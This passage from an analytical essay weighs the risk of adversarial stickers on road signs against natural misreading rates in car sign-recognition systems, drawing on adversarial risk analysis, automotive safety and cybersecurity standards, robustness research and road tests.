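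Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, explain the method from the defender's side. When the attacker can see the defence, the defender chooses the defence d that makes this sum as large as possible:

Σ π(a | d) × ψ(d, a)

The sum runs over the possible attacks a. The term ψ(d, a) is how good the outcome is for the defender, on average, when attack a meets defence d. The term π(a | d) is the probability the defender assigns to attack a once defence d is in place. *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) notes that this probability must depend on the defender's actions because an observant adversary's actions do. The sum reduces to ordinary risk analysis if π is the same for every defence, and to worst-case planning if π assigns probability 1 to the most damaging attack.

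To estimate π, the analyst imagines being the attacker. The real attacker's aims and beliefs are unknown, so the analyst draws a set at random from a plausible range, works out which attack someone with that set would choose, and repeats this many times. The share of draws that lead to a given attack becomes its probability. The analyst can add a level of reasoning by asking what the attacker expects the defender to do, and another by asking what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Banks and colleagues note that people rarely reason more than two levels deep outside highly structured games such as chess.

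In the example of the nine rebuilt junctions, suppose that every attack reaches 1,000 cars and always works. Some attackers survey the area and move to the tenth junction, which was not rebuilt. The others use whichever of the original ten is nearest to home, rebuilt or not. Before the rebuilding, every attack caused about ten crashes. Afterwards, assuming a fixed probability for each site gives one crash per attack, and planning for the worst case gives ten. If one attacker in ten surveys the area, the average is 1.9, and if half of them do, it is 5.5. The average now depends on how attackers choose their sites, which police files or interviews might help to establish.

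π remains a guess until somebody has evidence for it. Banks and colleagues call it the hardest quantity to obtain and admit that every version of the method takes significant effort. Simulating 10,000 imaginary attackers makes the result look precise, but the analyst chooses the range of aims and beliefs by judgement.

### Paying for attacks that nobody makes

Banks and colleagues write that game theory tends to produce pessimistic and expensive solutions because it assumes that the opponent will do the most damaging thing possible, but that "often opponents are not so ruthless or so calculating."

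Suppose daily sign inspections at the ten worst sites cost $1 million a year and stop every attack there. If there are twenty attacks a year, the inspections prevent 200 crashes, at a cost of $5,000 per crash. If there is one attack every ten years, they prevent an average of one crash a year, at a cost of $1 million. A planner who considers only the worst outcome would pay for the inspections in both cases. If the same money could instead halve natural misreadings at the ten sites, it would prevent 50 crashes a year, and inspections would prevent more only if there were more than five attacks a year.

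Spreading protection across targets can, however, save more lives than concentrating it on the likeliest one. Brown and Cox imagine two cities, A and B, where an attack has a 30% and a 60% chance of success respectively, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either. Heavy protection of B is best if the attacker knows only these odds, because they would then choose B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would succeed, there is a 40% chance that they will learn it would fail and attack A instead. Light protection of both cities then saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for heavy protection of B.

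On the same figures, lightly protecting both cities saves 60,000 fewer lives than protecting B if the attacker learns nothing, but 198,000 more if the attacker can research both cities and prefers A when either would work. Most people would accept that trade, but its appeal depends on Brown and Cox's assumption that an attack is being planned. They were writing about terrorism after September 2001. For stickers on road signs, it is uncertain whether anyone is planning an attack at all, and if nobody is, the hedge saves no lives.

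Measures that lower the conditional harm itself avoid much of this problem. If the region cuts the chance of a crash after a misreading tenfold at all ten bad junctions, for example by slowing the crossing traffic, it prevents 90 natural crashes a year and reduces the damage from an attack there from ten crashes to one. Preventing the natural crashes justifies the spending even if no one ever attacks. This is the best way to defend the argument from tolerance against the site-selection calculation, but it works only if designers look for sites where a misreading would be dangerous, including those where none has yet occurred.

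Some researchers have tried to judge how likely attacks are without a record of past ones. In *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, Chakraborty and Chen (2024) scored all the attacks on autonomous vehicles that researchers had reported from 2017 to 2023 by how likely people are to use them in real life. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers scored highest of eight categories. In *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, Grosse and Alahi (2024) reviewed more than 170 papers and rated exposure and severity in words instead of numbers. Such ratings can rank attacks, but they don't measure how many happen each year, and even the highest-ranked attacks may never happen.

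### Two sets of rules

Car makers deal with natural errors and attacks under different standards. The main one for natural errors is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known as SOTIF. It complements ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken circuit. A camera can work as designed and still misread a sign in low sun, and SOTIF covers hazards of this kind, including those from machine learning. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger them, change the design, and test until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

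*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) sets out a detailed safety argument for a machine-learning component that brakes for pedestrians, but leaves out security because SOTIF excludes antagonistic attacks.

*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (ISO/SAE 21434, 2021), a joint standard from ISO and SAE, covers attacks. Its method is threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), in which engineers list what they need to protect, describe how someone might attack it, and rate the impact and feasibility of each route. Feasibility replaces the frequency that a safety engineer would use. *Attack Feasibility*, by the software company itemis, explains that attackers choose the path of least effort rather than acting at random, so the rating measures how much effort an attack would take.

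One permitted way of rating an attack's feasibility is to add up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it needs. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give the scale that EVITA used, on which a total of 0 to 9 means the easiest kind of attack and 25 or more the hardest. Putting a bag over a stop sign takes minutes and no skill, inside knowledge or special equipment, so it might score 1 point, for access. An adversarial sticker might take an expert (6 points) up to a month (4), plus a point for access, for a total of 11, which is one step harder on the scale. These scores are illustrative, but whatever the exact scores, the easiest of several routes to the same damage sets the rating. The bag therefore sets the rating for hiding a stop sign, and the sticker does not change it, much as Gilmer and colleagues argued.

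The rule suits an attacker who can choose between routes, and a car maker gets no credit for blocking a difficult route while an easy one stays open. However, the rule does not account for the number of attacks. Covering a sign is as easy in a town where it happens weekly as in one where it has never happened. In EVITA's own example, cars receive false speed limits by radio. The safety risk is R5, on a scale from R0 to R7+, if the attacker can influence the roadside equipment by faking traffic conditions, and R1 if the attacker must take control of the equipment. The harm is the same in both cases, so the grades differ only because of the effort required. Neither grade can be compared with a count of natural crashes, such as 200 a year.

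UN Regulation 155, which entered into force in January 2021 according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, also requires manufacturers to assess these risks. A manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each vehicle type. The approval is based on a risk assessment, proportionate countermeasures and testing. Supplements have since improved the regulation's examples of spoofing and extended it to motorcycles and other light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2021).

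A sticker on a stop sign does not fall clearly under any of these rules, so a safety team and a security team could each reasonably leave it to the other. ISO's overview of the standards assigns weaknesses of AI algorithms to SOTIF, along with effects of the vehicle's surroundings such as weather and passive infrastructure, which would include road signs. It assigns attacks that exploit security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign is deliberately exploiting a weakness in an AI algorithm through a road sign. Regulation 155, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and the sticker touches no component of the car.

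The next editions are unlikely to close the gap. The second edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026 with the same exclusions. Krzeszewski (2025) reported in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that work on the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 was due to begin in 2026 and take at least three years, with no change of scope. In 2026, a working party of UNECE, the UN commission responsible for Regulation 155, adopted a draft to clarify that regulation's scope, with a vote due in March 2027. The NIS Cooperation Group (2026), which brings together the EU's national cybersecurity authorities, found that the current approval rules address many of the top risks to connected and automated vehicles but cannot cover all of them.

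### Attempts to combine them

Researchers have tried to combine the two methods, starting from either one. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) treats an attacked sensor as one more performance limit and applies the SOTIF cycle to find which parts of the vehicle fail and which stay safe. This is useful because a car's response to a misreading often does not depend on the cause, but it does not help estimate how often or where attacks will occur.

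Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, apply both the safety analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 to five weaknesses of neural networks in the same camera system. The two analyses sometimes give different results. Implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, pose a fairly low safety risk but a higher security risk, because an attacker can provoke them deliberately. A sticker that makes the network detect an empty road where there is a vehicle is rated high for impact, medium for feasibility and high for overall risk. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that they based the ratings on their own judgement, not on incident data.

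One rating in the threat analysis shows how easily reasoning about natural errors gets mixed up with reasoning about attacks. An unfamiliar object that makes the network fail gets a medium feasibility rating because it is a "rare input". Rarity makes a car less likely to meet such an object by chance, but it does little to stop an attacker from putting one on the road.

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, criticise earlier work for merely placing safety and security analyses side by side. They give random hardware failures and cyberattacks separate probability distributions over time, then link them with a copula, a function that combines the distributions and sets how strongly they depend on each other. Joint failures become more likely as the dependence strengthens and less likely when security patches are prompt. This puts accidents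 and attacks on a common scale. But they assume that the attack rate follows a fixed formula, αt^β, where t is time and α and β are constants, and this does not fit an attacker who studies the defences and goes to the one junction that nobody has rebuilt.

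## What a natural error rate implies about worst-case errors

In the invented examples of bad junctions, a sticker could make every car misread a sign that cars otherwise almost always read correctly. This assumption may overstate what an attacker can do. If natural errors and errors caused by attacks come from the same weakness, a sign reader that rarely errs without an attack might also be hard to fool, and engineers could judge both risks by counting natural errors.

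Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued that errors in random noise and errors under small adversarial changes are the same phenomenon. They also showed mathematically why a very low error rate gives so little protection against such changes.

### From noise to the nearest error

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of each pixel, scaled here from 0 to 1. The image can be treated as a point in a space with 150,528 dimensions, and any change to the image moves the point. The length of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers. The classifier gives a wrong answer beyond some boundary in this space.

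Suppose that the boundary is flat, as it is for the simplest classifiers. Gaussian noise of scale s adds to each number a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. In any single direction, that part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. The share m of noisy copies that the classifier misreads is therefore the chance that this part exceeds the distance d to the boundary:

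m = Φ(−d/s)

Here, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −s × Φ⁻¹(m)

which is positive as long as the classifier misreads fewer than half of the copies.

If s is 0.1 and m is 1%, Φ⁻¹(m) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. The noise is much longer, typically 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, because the squares of its values add up over all 150,528 numbers in the image. Random noise of that length causes a misreading once in 100 times, but a change of just over 0.23 in the right direction causes one every time. Altering about 3,500 of the numbers by one brightness step out of 255 makes a change of about 0.23, which nobody would notice.

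Lowering the error rate at the same noise scale moves the nearest error away very slowly:

| Noisy copies misread | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

Cutting the error rate from one in 100 to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. Doubling the strength of the noise while keeping the error rate at 1% has about the same effect. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise, of scale 0.6, the error rate would have to be below one in 10¹⁵ to push the nearest error beyond a distance of 5. Changes smaller than that are almost imperceptible.

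In this formula, m is the error rate over noisy copies of one image, so we cannot directly substitute an error rate measured on the road. The 0.49% of signs that Qualcomm's system missed, for example, might be a few signs that it misses every time.

### Curved boundaries

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so the formula is only approximate for them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality holds for any boundary, but it applies to the distance from a typical noisy copy instead of the clean image. If a classifier misreads a share m of the noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within −s × Φ⁻¹(m) of an error. With the same numbers as before, that distance is again 0.23.

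The clean image could still be far from any error. Suppose a classifier errs only when the noise is longer than 38.96, which is true of about 1% of copies. A typical copy, with noise of length 38.80, is 0.16 from an error, but the clean image is 38.96 from one.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the flat case, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each image, they found the noise scale at which the network misread 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat prediction. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

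The prediction can be well off for a single image. When noise of scale 0.08 was added to copies of one panda photograph, the network classified 0.1% of them as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But the search also found an error at 0.024, which the network classified as an indri, a kind of lemur. Such searches can miss the closest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

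These measurements support part of the argument that attacks add little. A small adversarial change exploits the same region of errors that random noise sometimes hits, so it does not reveal a new kind of flaw. But a low natural error rate does not imply that attacks are difficult, because random noise is spread over 150,528 directions, while an attacker who knows the right direction can concentrate the whole change in it.

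### Training against one to resist the other

If the two kinds of error are so closely related, training a network to resist one should help with the other. In 2019, Ford and colleagues found that it often did. Training on noisy images moderately improved resistance to attacks, and adversarial training greatly improved accuracy in noise. They also tested several published defences that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective against attacks. None of these helped in noise either, so a simple noise test would have revealed that they were ineffective.

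Training that improves average accuracy on corrupted images can reduce accuracy on particular corruptions, some of which matter on the road. On a set of common corruptions, such as blur, snow and pixelation, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network averaged 76.3% accuracy. Adversarial training raised the average to 80.9%, and training with mild noise raised it to 81.2%. In the heaviest fog, however, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 44.2% with adversarial training and to 38.0% with noise training. At the lowest contrast, it fell from 85.7% to 55.3% and 19.4%, respectively. An engineer who looked only at the averages would have chosen either method over ordinary training and made the network much worse in fog.

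A network that reads handwritten digits was another exception. Adversarial training made it resistant to small changes, but its accuracy on images with Gaussian noise fell from 96.9% to 78.2%. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes without making the network better at reading digits.

Newer and larger comparisons suggest that the benefit runs mainly in one direction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 229 models and concluded that training against attacks usually improves resistance to random noise as well, but not the other way round. Their results for one network on CIFAR-10 show the difference:

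| Training | Untouched images | Weak random noise | Strong random noise | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0% |
| With attacks | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

The noise columns count only images that the network reads correctly without noise, so some of their figures exceed the accuracy on untouched images. The network in the middle row misread fewer than 1% of copies with weak noise, yet the attack fooled it every time. This is unsurprising under the flat-boundary formula, in which lowering the error rate in weak noise barely increases the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues trained with much stronger noise, which may be why they found some benefit against attacks.

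The kind of natural error also matters. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added random variation inside a small image classifier while training it. They based the variation on recordings of how altered images changed the network's internal signals. Variation modelled on Gaussian noise protected the network against attacks about as well as variation modelled on attacks. Under a weak attack, accuracy was 69% with the noise-based variation and 72% with the attack-based variation. Under a strong attack, it was 33% and 25% respectively. Variation modelled on one type of natural alteration, such as motion blur, gave little or no protection against most other types.

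The link is even weaker for systems that find objects in a scene. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 object detectors and found no correlation between resistance to attacks and resistance to blur, weather and other corruptions. The main corruption score was each detector's worst result, and every detector scored so low that a correlation would have been hard to see, but the paper reports similar findings with average scores. Among 76 models that label every pixel of a scene, the correlation was positive but not strong, and it appeared for only one of two ways of limiting the attack.

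Good performance in noise is weak evidence that a perception system is secure against attack, and a system that performs well both in noise and under attack may still perform poorly in fog.

### Stickers are not noise

Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 criticism of research on tiny changes also applies to the formula, because real attackers are not confined to tiny changes. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) assumes an attacker who can put one square sticker on a sign, covering up to 2.4% of the pixels in any colours. On a 224 by 224 image, the largest such sticker covers about 3,600 of the 150,528 numbers. If it changes each of them by half the full range, the change has a length of about 30, over 100 times the distance of 0.23 in the example. At that length, whether the nearest error is at 0.23 or 0.48 matters little compared with whether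 any pattern confined to the sticker causes an error, which cannot be determined from the formula. The formula also does not apply to a fallen sign, because the classifier then has no sign to read.

Tests on traffic signs are more informative. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, trained four networks on German road signs and tested them on images of signs with shadows, light or printed patches that had been optimised to fool a different network. Training with Gaussian noise and blur lowered the accuracy of all four networks by 1 to 6 percentage points on patched signs and by 13 to 23 points on shadowed ones. Accuracy on untouched signs also fell, by 2 to 7 points, so part of the loss was unrelated to the attacks. On a second collection of signs, the effect on patched signs was mixed.

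The same experiments directly test whether a low natural error rate protects against stickers. The team's own training method, which uses written descriptions of each sign, cut one network's errors on untouched signs 400-fold, from 4% to 0.01%, but raised its accuracy on patched signs only from 50.4% to 54.8%. The network still misread 45% of the patched signs, even though the patches were only transfer attacks. These were benchmark images, and a car that sees a sign in many frames may do better, but the result makes the assumption about stickers in the earlier examples more plausible.

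Training on a natural problem can help against stickers if the two are similar enough. The defence in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* blacks out parts of the image before the network reads it, to remove any sticker. This works only if the network can still recognise a sign with its central symbol covered. The researchers therefore covered part of every training image, much as a branch might. The share of signs guaranteed to be read correctly, whatever the sticker's pattern, rose from 4.8% to 60.0%.

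Training directly against attacks has a similar limitation. In *AdROD* (2026), a study of object detectors for cars, adversarial training worked well when the test attack resembled the training attack. It helped less against a different type of patch, and less still when the training had also been for a different kind of object.

Some attacks look just like natural damage. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) designed patterns of wear that fool a sign classifier, printed them on images of 50 speed limit signs, and found that they still worked when photographed from various distances and angles. These patterns differ from natural wear only in that somebody chose them. Training on worn signs may well help against such attacks, but counting how often cars misread naturally worn signs would not show how easily an attacker can find a pattern that causes a misreading.

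### Small errors that make a car crash

A misreading matters only if it changes how the car drives. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at the British company Five AI looked for perception errors that seem minor but cause a crash. They studied how cars perceive other vehicles, not signs, and altered the list of nearby vehicles that the planner receives rather than the camera images. In each frame, they could shift a vehicle, turn it slightly or delete it.

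They tested two planners in five situations in the CARLA simulator. They first built a statistical model of the errors that a real camera-lidar detector makes on recorded drives. They then adjusted the driving system until 100 random sequences of such errors caused no collision in any situation.

The researchers began the search for dangerous errors with a crude one, deleting all detections of one vehicle for the whole drive. If the car crashed, they shortened the gap step by step to find the briefest one that still caused a crash. A random search then restored some of the missing detections, usually with small errors in position and direction, and kept a change only if the overall perception score rose and the car still crashed.

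One of the scores was the nuScenes detection score, on which 1 is perfect. Half of it depends on how reliably the detector finds objects, and the other half on how accurately it describes the ones it finds, for instance their position and size. These are the best-scoring crashes that the search found for this measure:

| Situation | Missed detections | Average position error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
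| Following a car in lane | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
| Following an overtaking car | 67 of 682 | 0.00 m | 0.94 |
| Overtaking | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Right turn | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Left turn | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

In most of the crashes, perception scored better than the real detector does on 99% of recorded drives. Lane following, the simplest task, was the only one in which a crash required obviously poor perception.

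The errors were also plausible. Under the statistical model, they were about as likely as the real detector's most typical errors, ranking between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Yet none of the 100 random sequences in each situation had caused a crash. A sequence can be typical and still be one of the few that do. The chance of a crash depends on how many dangerous sequences there are, which Sadeghi and colleagues could not calculate. They did find that small random changes to the dangerous sequences usually prevented the crash while the perception score stayed high. This suggests that such failures are rare in ordinary driving, but 100 runs without a collision cannot show how rare, because they are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3% per run.

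An average score hides these failures because it gives every detection the same weight, whether the other vehicle is 80 metres away or about to cross the car's path. The conditional harm h(s) in the risk sum gives far more weight to the second case. The errors the search found were concentrated when the two vehicles were close. On the left turn, an average position error of 0.06 metres over 389 detections adds up to about 23 metres. If most of that fell within 20 frames, the other car would appear more than a metre out of place just when the planner had to decide whether to go.

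A better score may not solve the problem. Sadeghi and colleagues also used a version of the score that penalises losing a vehicle for many frames in a row, since tracking software can bridge short gaps. The search then replaced most of the missed detections with small shifts in position, and the car still crashed. On the overtaking manoeuvre, missed detections fell from 22 to two.

The study does not show that anyone could cause these errors from the roadside. The attacker would need to control what the car perceives in each frame, and because the dangerous sequences are isolated, a small mistake by the attacker would usually keep the car safe. Attacks on image classifiers need less precision. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, a change of length 0.12 made the network choose the wrong class with 61% confidence, and going 0.07 further raised that to 99%.

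The search is useful to engineers even if no attacker could carry out the attacks it finds. It uncovered weaknesses that random testing had missed, such as a tracker's vulnerability to small, successive shifts in position. Sadeghi and colleagues recommend that developers of self-driving systems include this kind of worst-case analysis in their testing.

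## How often vehicles misread the road without an attacker

The example of the ten bad sites assumed that cars misread signs on 1% of passes. Road tests have measured error rates for one common task, keeping track of the speed limit, and most are well above 1%.

### Speed limits

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, published the most detailed recent test in June 2026. Its team spent more than three weeks driving an MG ZS, a BMW i5 and a Tesla Model Y over about 4,500 miles of varied roads, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Thatcham scored each car's speed assistance on the share of the distance over which it displayed the right limit, which is the European approval measure, and on the share of limit changes it got right. Thatcham ignored delays of up to two seconds and counted an error when a car displayed the wrong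 new limit or missed the change altogether, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

| Car | Distance with the wrong limit | Limit changes the car got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 8.7% | 25.7% |
| Tesla Model Y | just over 2% | 17.4% |
| BMW i5 | 1.6% | 9.7% |

The two columns would match if a wrong limit stayed on the display as long as a right one. Judging from the figures, an average error lasted about a third of the distance between two limit changes in the MG and about a sixth in the BMW. Either the cars soon corrected their errors or they made most of them where a limit applied only briefly.

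Short stretches barely affect the European measure. Suppose a car drives 100 miles of country road with a limit of 60 mph, except for ten half-mile stretches past junctions and schools, where the limit is 40. If the car misses every 40 sign, it still displays the right limit for 95% of the distance and passes, although it gets 10 of the 20 limit changes wrong. Road authorities often set a lower limit because a place is dangerous, so the approval test may give little weight to the most serious errors.

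The car that made the fewest errors made larger ones than another car in the test. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually 10 mph too high or too low, while the BMW was much further out. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) quotes Al-Ani's proposal to filter out any reading that is not a legal limit in the country. This would easily remove some natural errors but do little against an attacker, who can choose a false limit that is legal.

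Three cars are a small sample, although Thatcham says their systems represent about 10% of those in new cars. Older studies found broadly similar error rates. VUFO (2018), a German accident research institute, describes how the motoring club ADAC tested five cars, each combining a camera with GPS, on public roads with fixed, temporary and electronic signs. The cars missed or misread about 10% of the signs. In earlier studies that VUFO collected, accuracy ranged from 75% to 97% in real traffic and from 83% to 89% at night, and the only figure for rain was 75%. VUFO concluded that systems err about 10% of the time in normal conditions and 15% to 25% of the time in rain or at night, but it had found few studies of bad conditions.

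*Smart Automotive Technology Adherence to the Law*, a 2021 study of three cars in the London area, reports that a BMW 7 Series read one 30 mph sign on an urban lane as 80 on repeated trips. The BMW and a Vauxhall also misread small signs and mistook stickers on the backs of delivery vans and lorries for speed limits. A page of Kia's manual, *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, warns owners about problems with bad weather, signs in shadow, signs between a main road and its exit, and signs attached to other vehicles.

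Some natural errors result from deliberate acts that were not aimed at cars. According to VUFO, car makers surveyed in 2015 ranked vandalism and graffiti among the most serious obstacles to sign recognition, along with badly positioned and hidden signs.

### What the percentages count

The MG's 25.7% is about 50 times the 0.49% of signs that Qualcomm's system missed, but Qualcomm's figure excludes misclassified signs, while Thatcham counted wrong limits on the display, whatever the cause.

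The error rate per image can differ from the error rate per sign, because a vehicle may capture each sign more than once. *A System for Traffic Violation Detection*, published in 2014, describes a prototype that processed up to four images a second, enough to capture each sign at least twice at 100 km/h. Over 2,000 km of test drives, scored image by image, it detected about 90% of relevant signs in clear weather. With two images of each sign, it could miss anywhere from about 1% of signs, if failures in the two images were independent, to about 10%, if the failures came from a cause such as low sun, which would probably affect both images equally.

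The error rate per trip also depends on how the errors cluster. A car that misreads 1% of signs at random and passes 50 on a trip has a 39% chance of at least one misreading. If the car instead always misreads the same 1% of signs and never misreads the rest, a commuter whose route includes one of those signs sees an error on every trip, while a commuter on another route may never see one.

Map data makes it harder still to tell how often the camera is wrong. Al-Ani said the Tesla struggled in the countryside, where its map data was poorer, so some of its errors may have come from the map rather than the camera. A good map can also hide a camera error by supplying the right limit. In the London tests, the map had the right limit in the cases the researchers examined, but the camera's wrong reading appeared to override it. Thatcham's and ADAC's figures therefore describe the whole system.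 They help estimate what drivers experience, but they do not directly give p(s), the probability of a misread sign in the risk sum.

### Lane markings, stop signs and traffic lights

For lane markings, the available road figures mostly measure steering, which depends only partly on perception. AAA's *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), a test by the American motoring organisation, recorded inadequate lane centring once every 11.3 miles, about once every 32 minutes. The conditions were easy for a camera, since the testers drove on limited-access highways by day, for an average of 342 miles per vehicle, according to the technology news site DIGIT. Traffic was heavy, with an average speed of about 21 mph. AAA's figure is not a rate of misread markings, because a car that detects both lines correctly can still steer badly between them.

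Detection studies make these systems look much more reliable. *Physical and Digital Infrastructure Readiness Index for Connected and Automated Vehicles* cites a literature review that put the success rate of lane detection and tracking near 99% in dry weather and light rain. This is compatible with AAA's result. If a camera takes 30 images a second and the software misreads the lane in 1% of them, it makes about 580 errors in 32 minutes. Most would last a fraction of a second and never affect the steering.

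Neither figure covers heavy rain, darkness or worn paint, but drivers' opinions suggest that performance is worse in those conditions. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) drew on almost 13,500 survey responses, mainly from European drivers, and found that drivers were especially dissatisfied with lane keeping on country roads and in bad weather. About 31% of drivers switch lane keeping off, compared with 13% for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Drivers may switch a system off because it misreads the road or because its correct interventions annoy them, so these percentages can't be used as error rates.

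There is less evidence on stop signs and traffic lights. Of the three cars in the London tests, only the BMW could recognise stop signs. It read the fixed ones correctly but missed those held up by school crossing guards, and in almost half of its encounters with guards it identified the guard as a small stationary vehicle. None of the cars recognised traffic lights. The BMW did not brake for the stop signs it recognised, so missing one made no difference to how it drove. A car that does brake for stop signs could drive through a school crossing without stopping if it made the same error.

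### Half a million misreadings a day

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that a million cars each pass 50 signs a day and misread 1% of them:

1,000,000 × 50 × 0.01 = 500,000 misreadings a day

That is about 180 million a year. If each one had even a one in 100,000 chance of causing an injury, there would be about 1,800 injury crashes a year, or one for every 550 cars. Insurers would presumably notice. The actual probability of harm must depend on what happens after the misreading, so suppose further that:

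- maps correct half of the misreadings, which leaves 250,000 a day;
- one in ten of the remaining cars adjusts its own speed to the limit, while the others only display it, which leaves 25,000;
- drivers correct 99% of those, which leaves 250;
- one in 1,000 of the rest ends in a collision, because the road is usually clear or somebody else brakes.

The result is one collision every four days, or about 91 a year. The conditional harm is one collision per 2 million misreadings. (Thatcham's error rates already include any corrections from maps, so a calculation that starts from them should skip the first step.)

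If drivers correct only 90% of the misreadings that affect speed, collisions rise tenfold, to about 910 a year. In AAA's test, drivers had to intervene about once every 11 minutes. The cars produced a notable event every 3.2 miles, most often a poor response to another vehicle cutting in, and the driver had to intervene in 85% of these events. Those drivers were there to watch for mistakes, so an ordinary commuter may react later.

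Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also assumes that the steps fail independently. In fog, a driver may be no better than the camera at reading a sign, and the driver behind may be slow to see brake lights. But a commuter whose car misreads the same sign every morning soon learns to ignore the display there. Some of ordinary traffic's tolerance of misreadings may come from this familiarity, which would not help if somebody altered a sign that the car had always read correctly.

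### When a misreading reaches the brakes

Misread speed limits are harder to ignore when a car controls its own speed. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes a Belgian road-safety group's test of Tesla's system, which drives the car while a human supervises. The car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels. Claims Journal's headline, *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), attributes the problem to misread limits. But the result doesn't show how often the system misreads signs, because it counts zones rather than signs and a car can speed past a sign it has read correctly.

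A car that reads a speed limit as lower than it is can brake without warning. Brussels Signal's *Another state launches probe into driver-assisted systems after reports of ‘phantom breaking’* (2026) describes cars braking sharply on motorways because they detected a 70 km/h sign meant for an exit, or a small speed limit sign on the back of a lorry. Cars have also mistaken a 30 or 50 km/h sign on a parallel road for the motorway's limit. In April 2025, a Peugeot 208 travelling at about 120 km/h on the French A40 braked fully for no visible reason, according to its driver, and caused a rear-end collision. After the driver spoke to local media, hundreds of others came forward. By mid-2025 there were more than 300 detailed accounts of sudden braking, some of which had ended in collisions.

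These accounts show that false readings can contribute to crashes, but they do not give a rate of harm per misread sign. Automatic emergency braking can also react to shadows, overhead signs or a dirty windscreen, and drivers can rarely tell which of these was the cause. The number of reports also depends heavily on publicity, since most of these reports came after one driver's story. To collect better evidence, the French transport ministry began a survey of drivers and manufacturers in October 2025, and the Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Signalements freinages intempestifs* form lets drivers report unwarranted braking. Topalidou (2026), in *Drivers in France take legal action over ‘phantom braking’*, reports that eleven drivers had filed a legal complaint by July 2026, while the ministry was still looking into possible software or sensor faults.

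Suppose that a million French cars misread signs at the rate in the illustration, and that all 300 accounts describe sudden braking caused by misread signs in a single year. There would be roughly one report for every 600,000 misreadings. If only one driver in 100 reported such an event, there would be one case of sudden braking for every 6,000 misreadings. Only some of these events ended in a collision, so the risk of a collision from a single misreading would be lower still.

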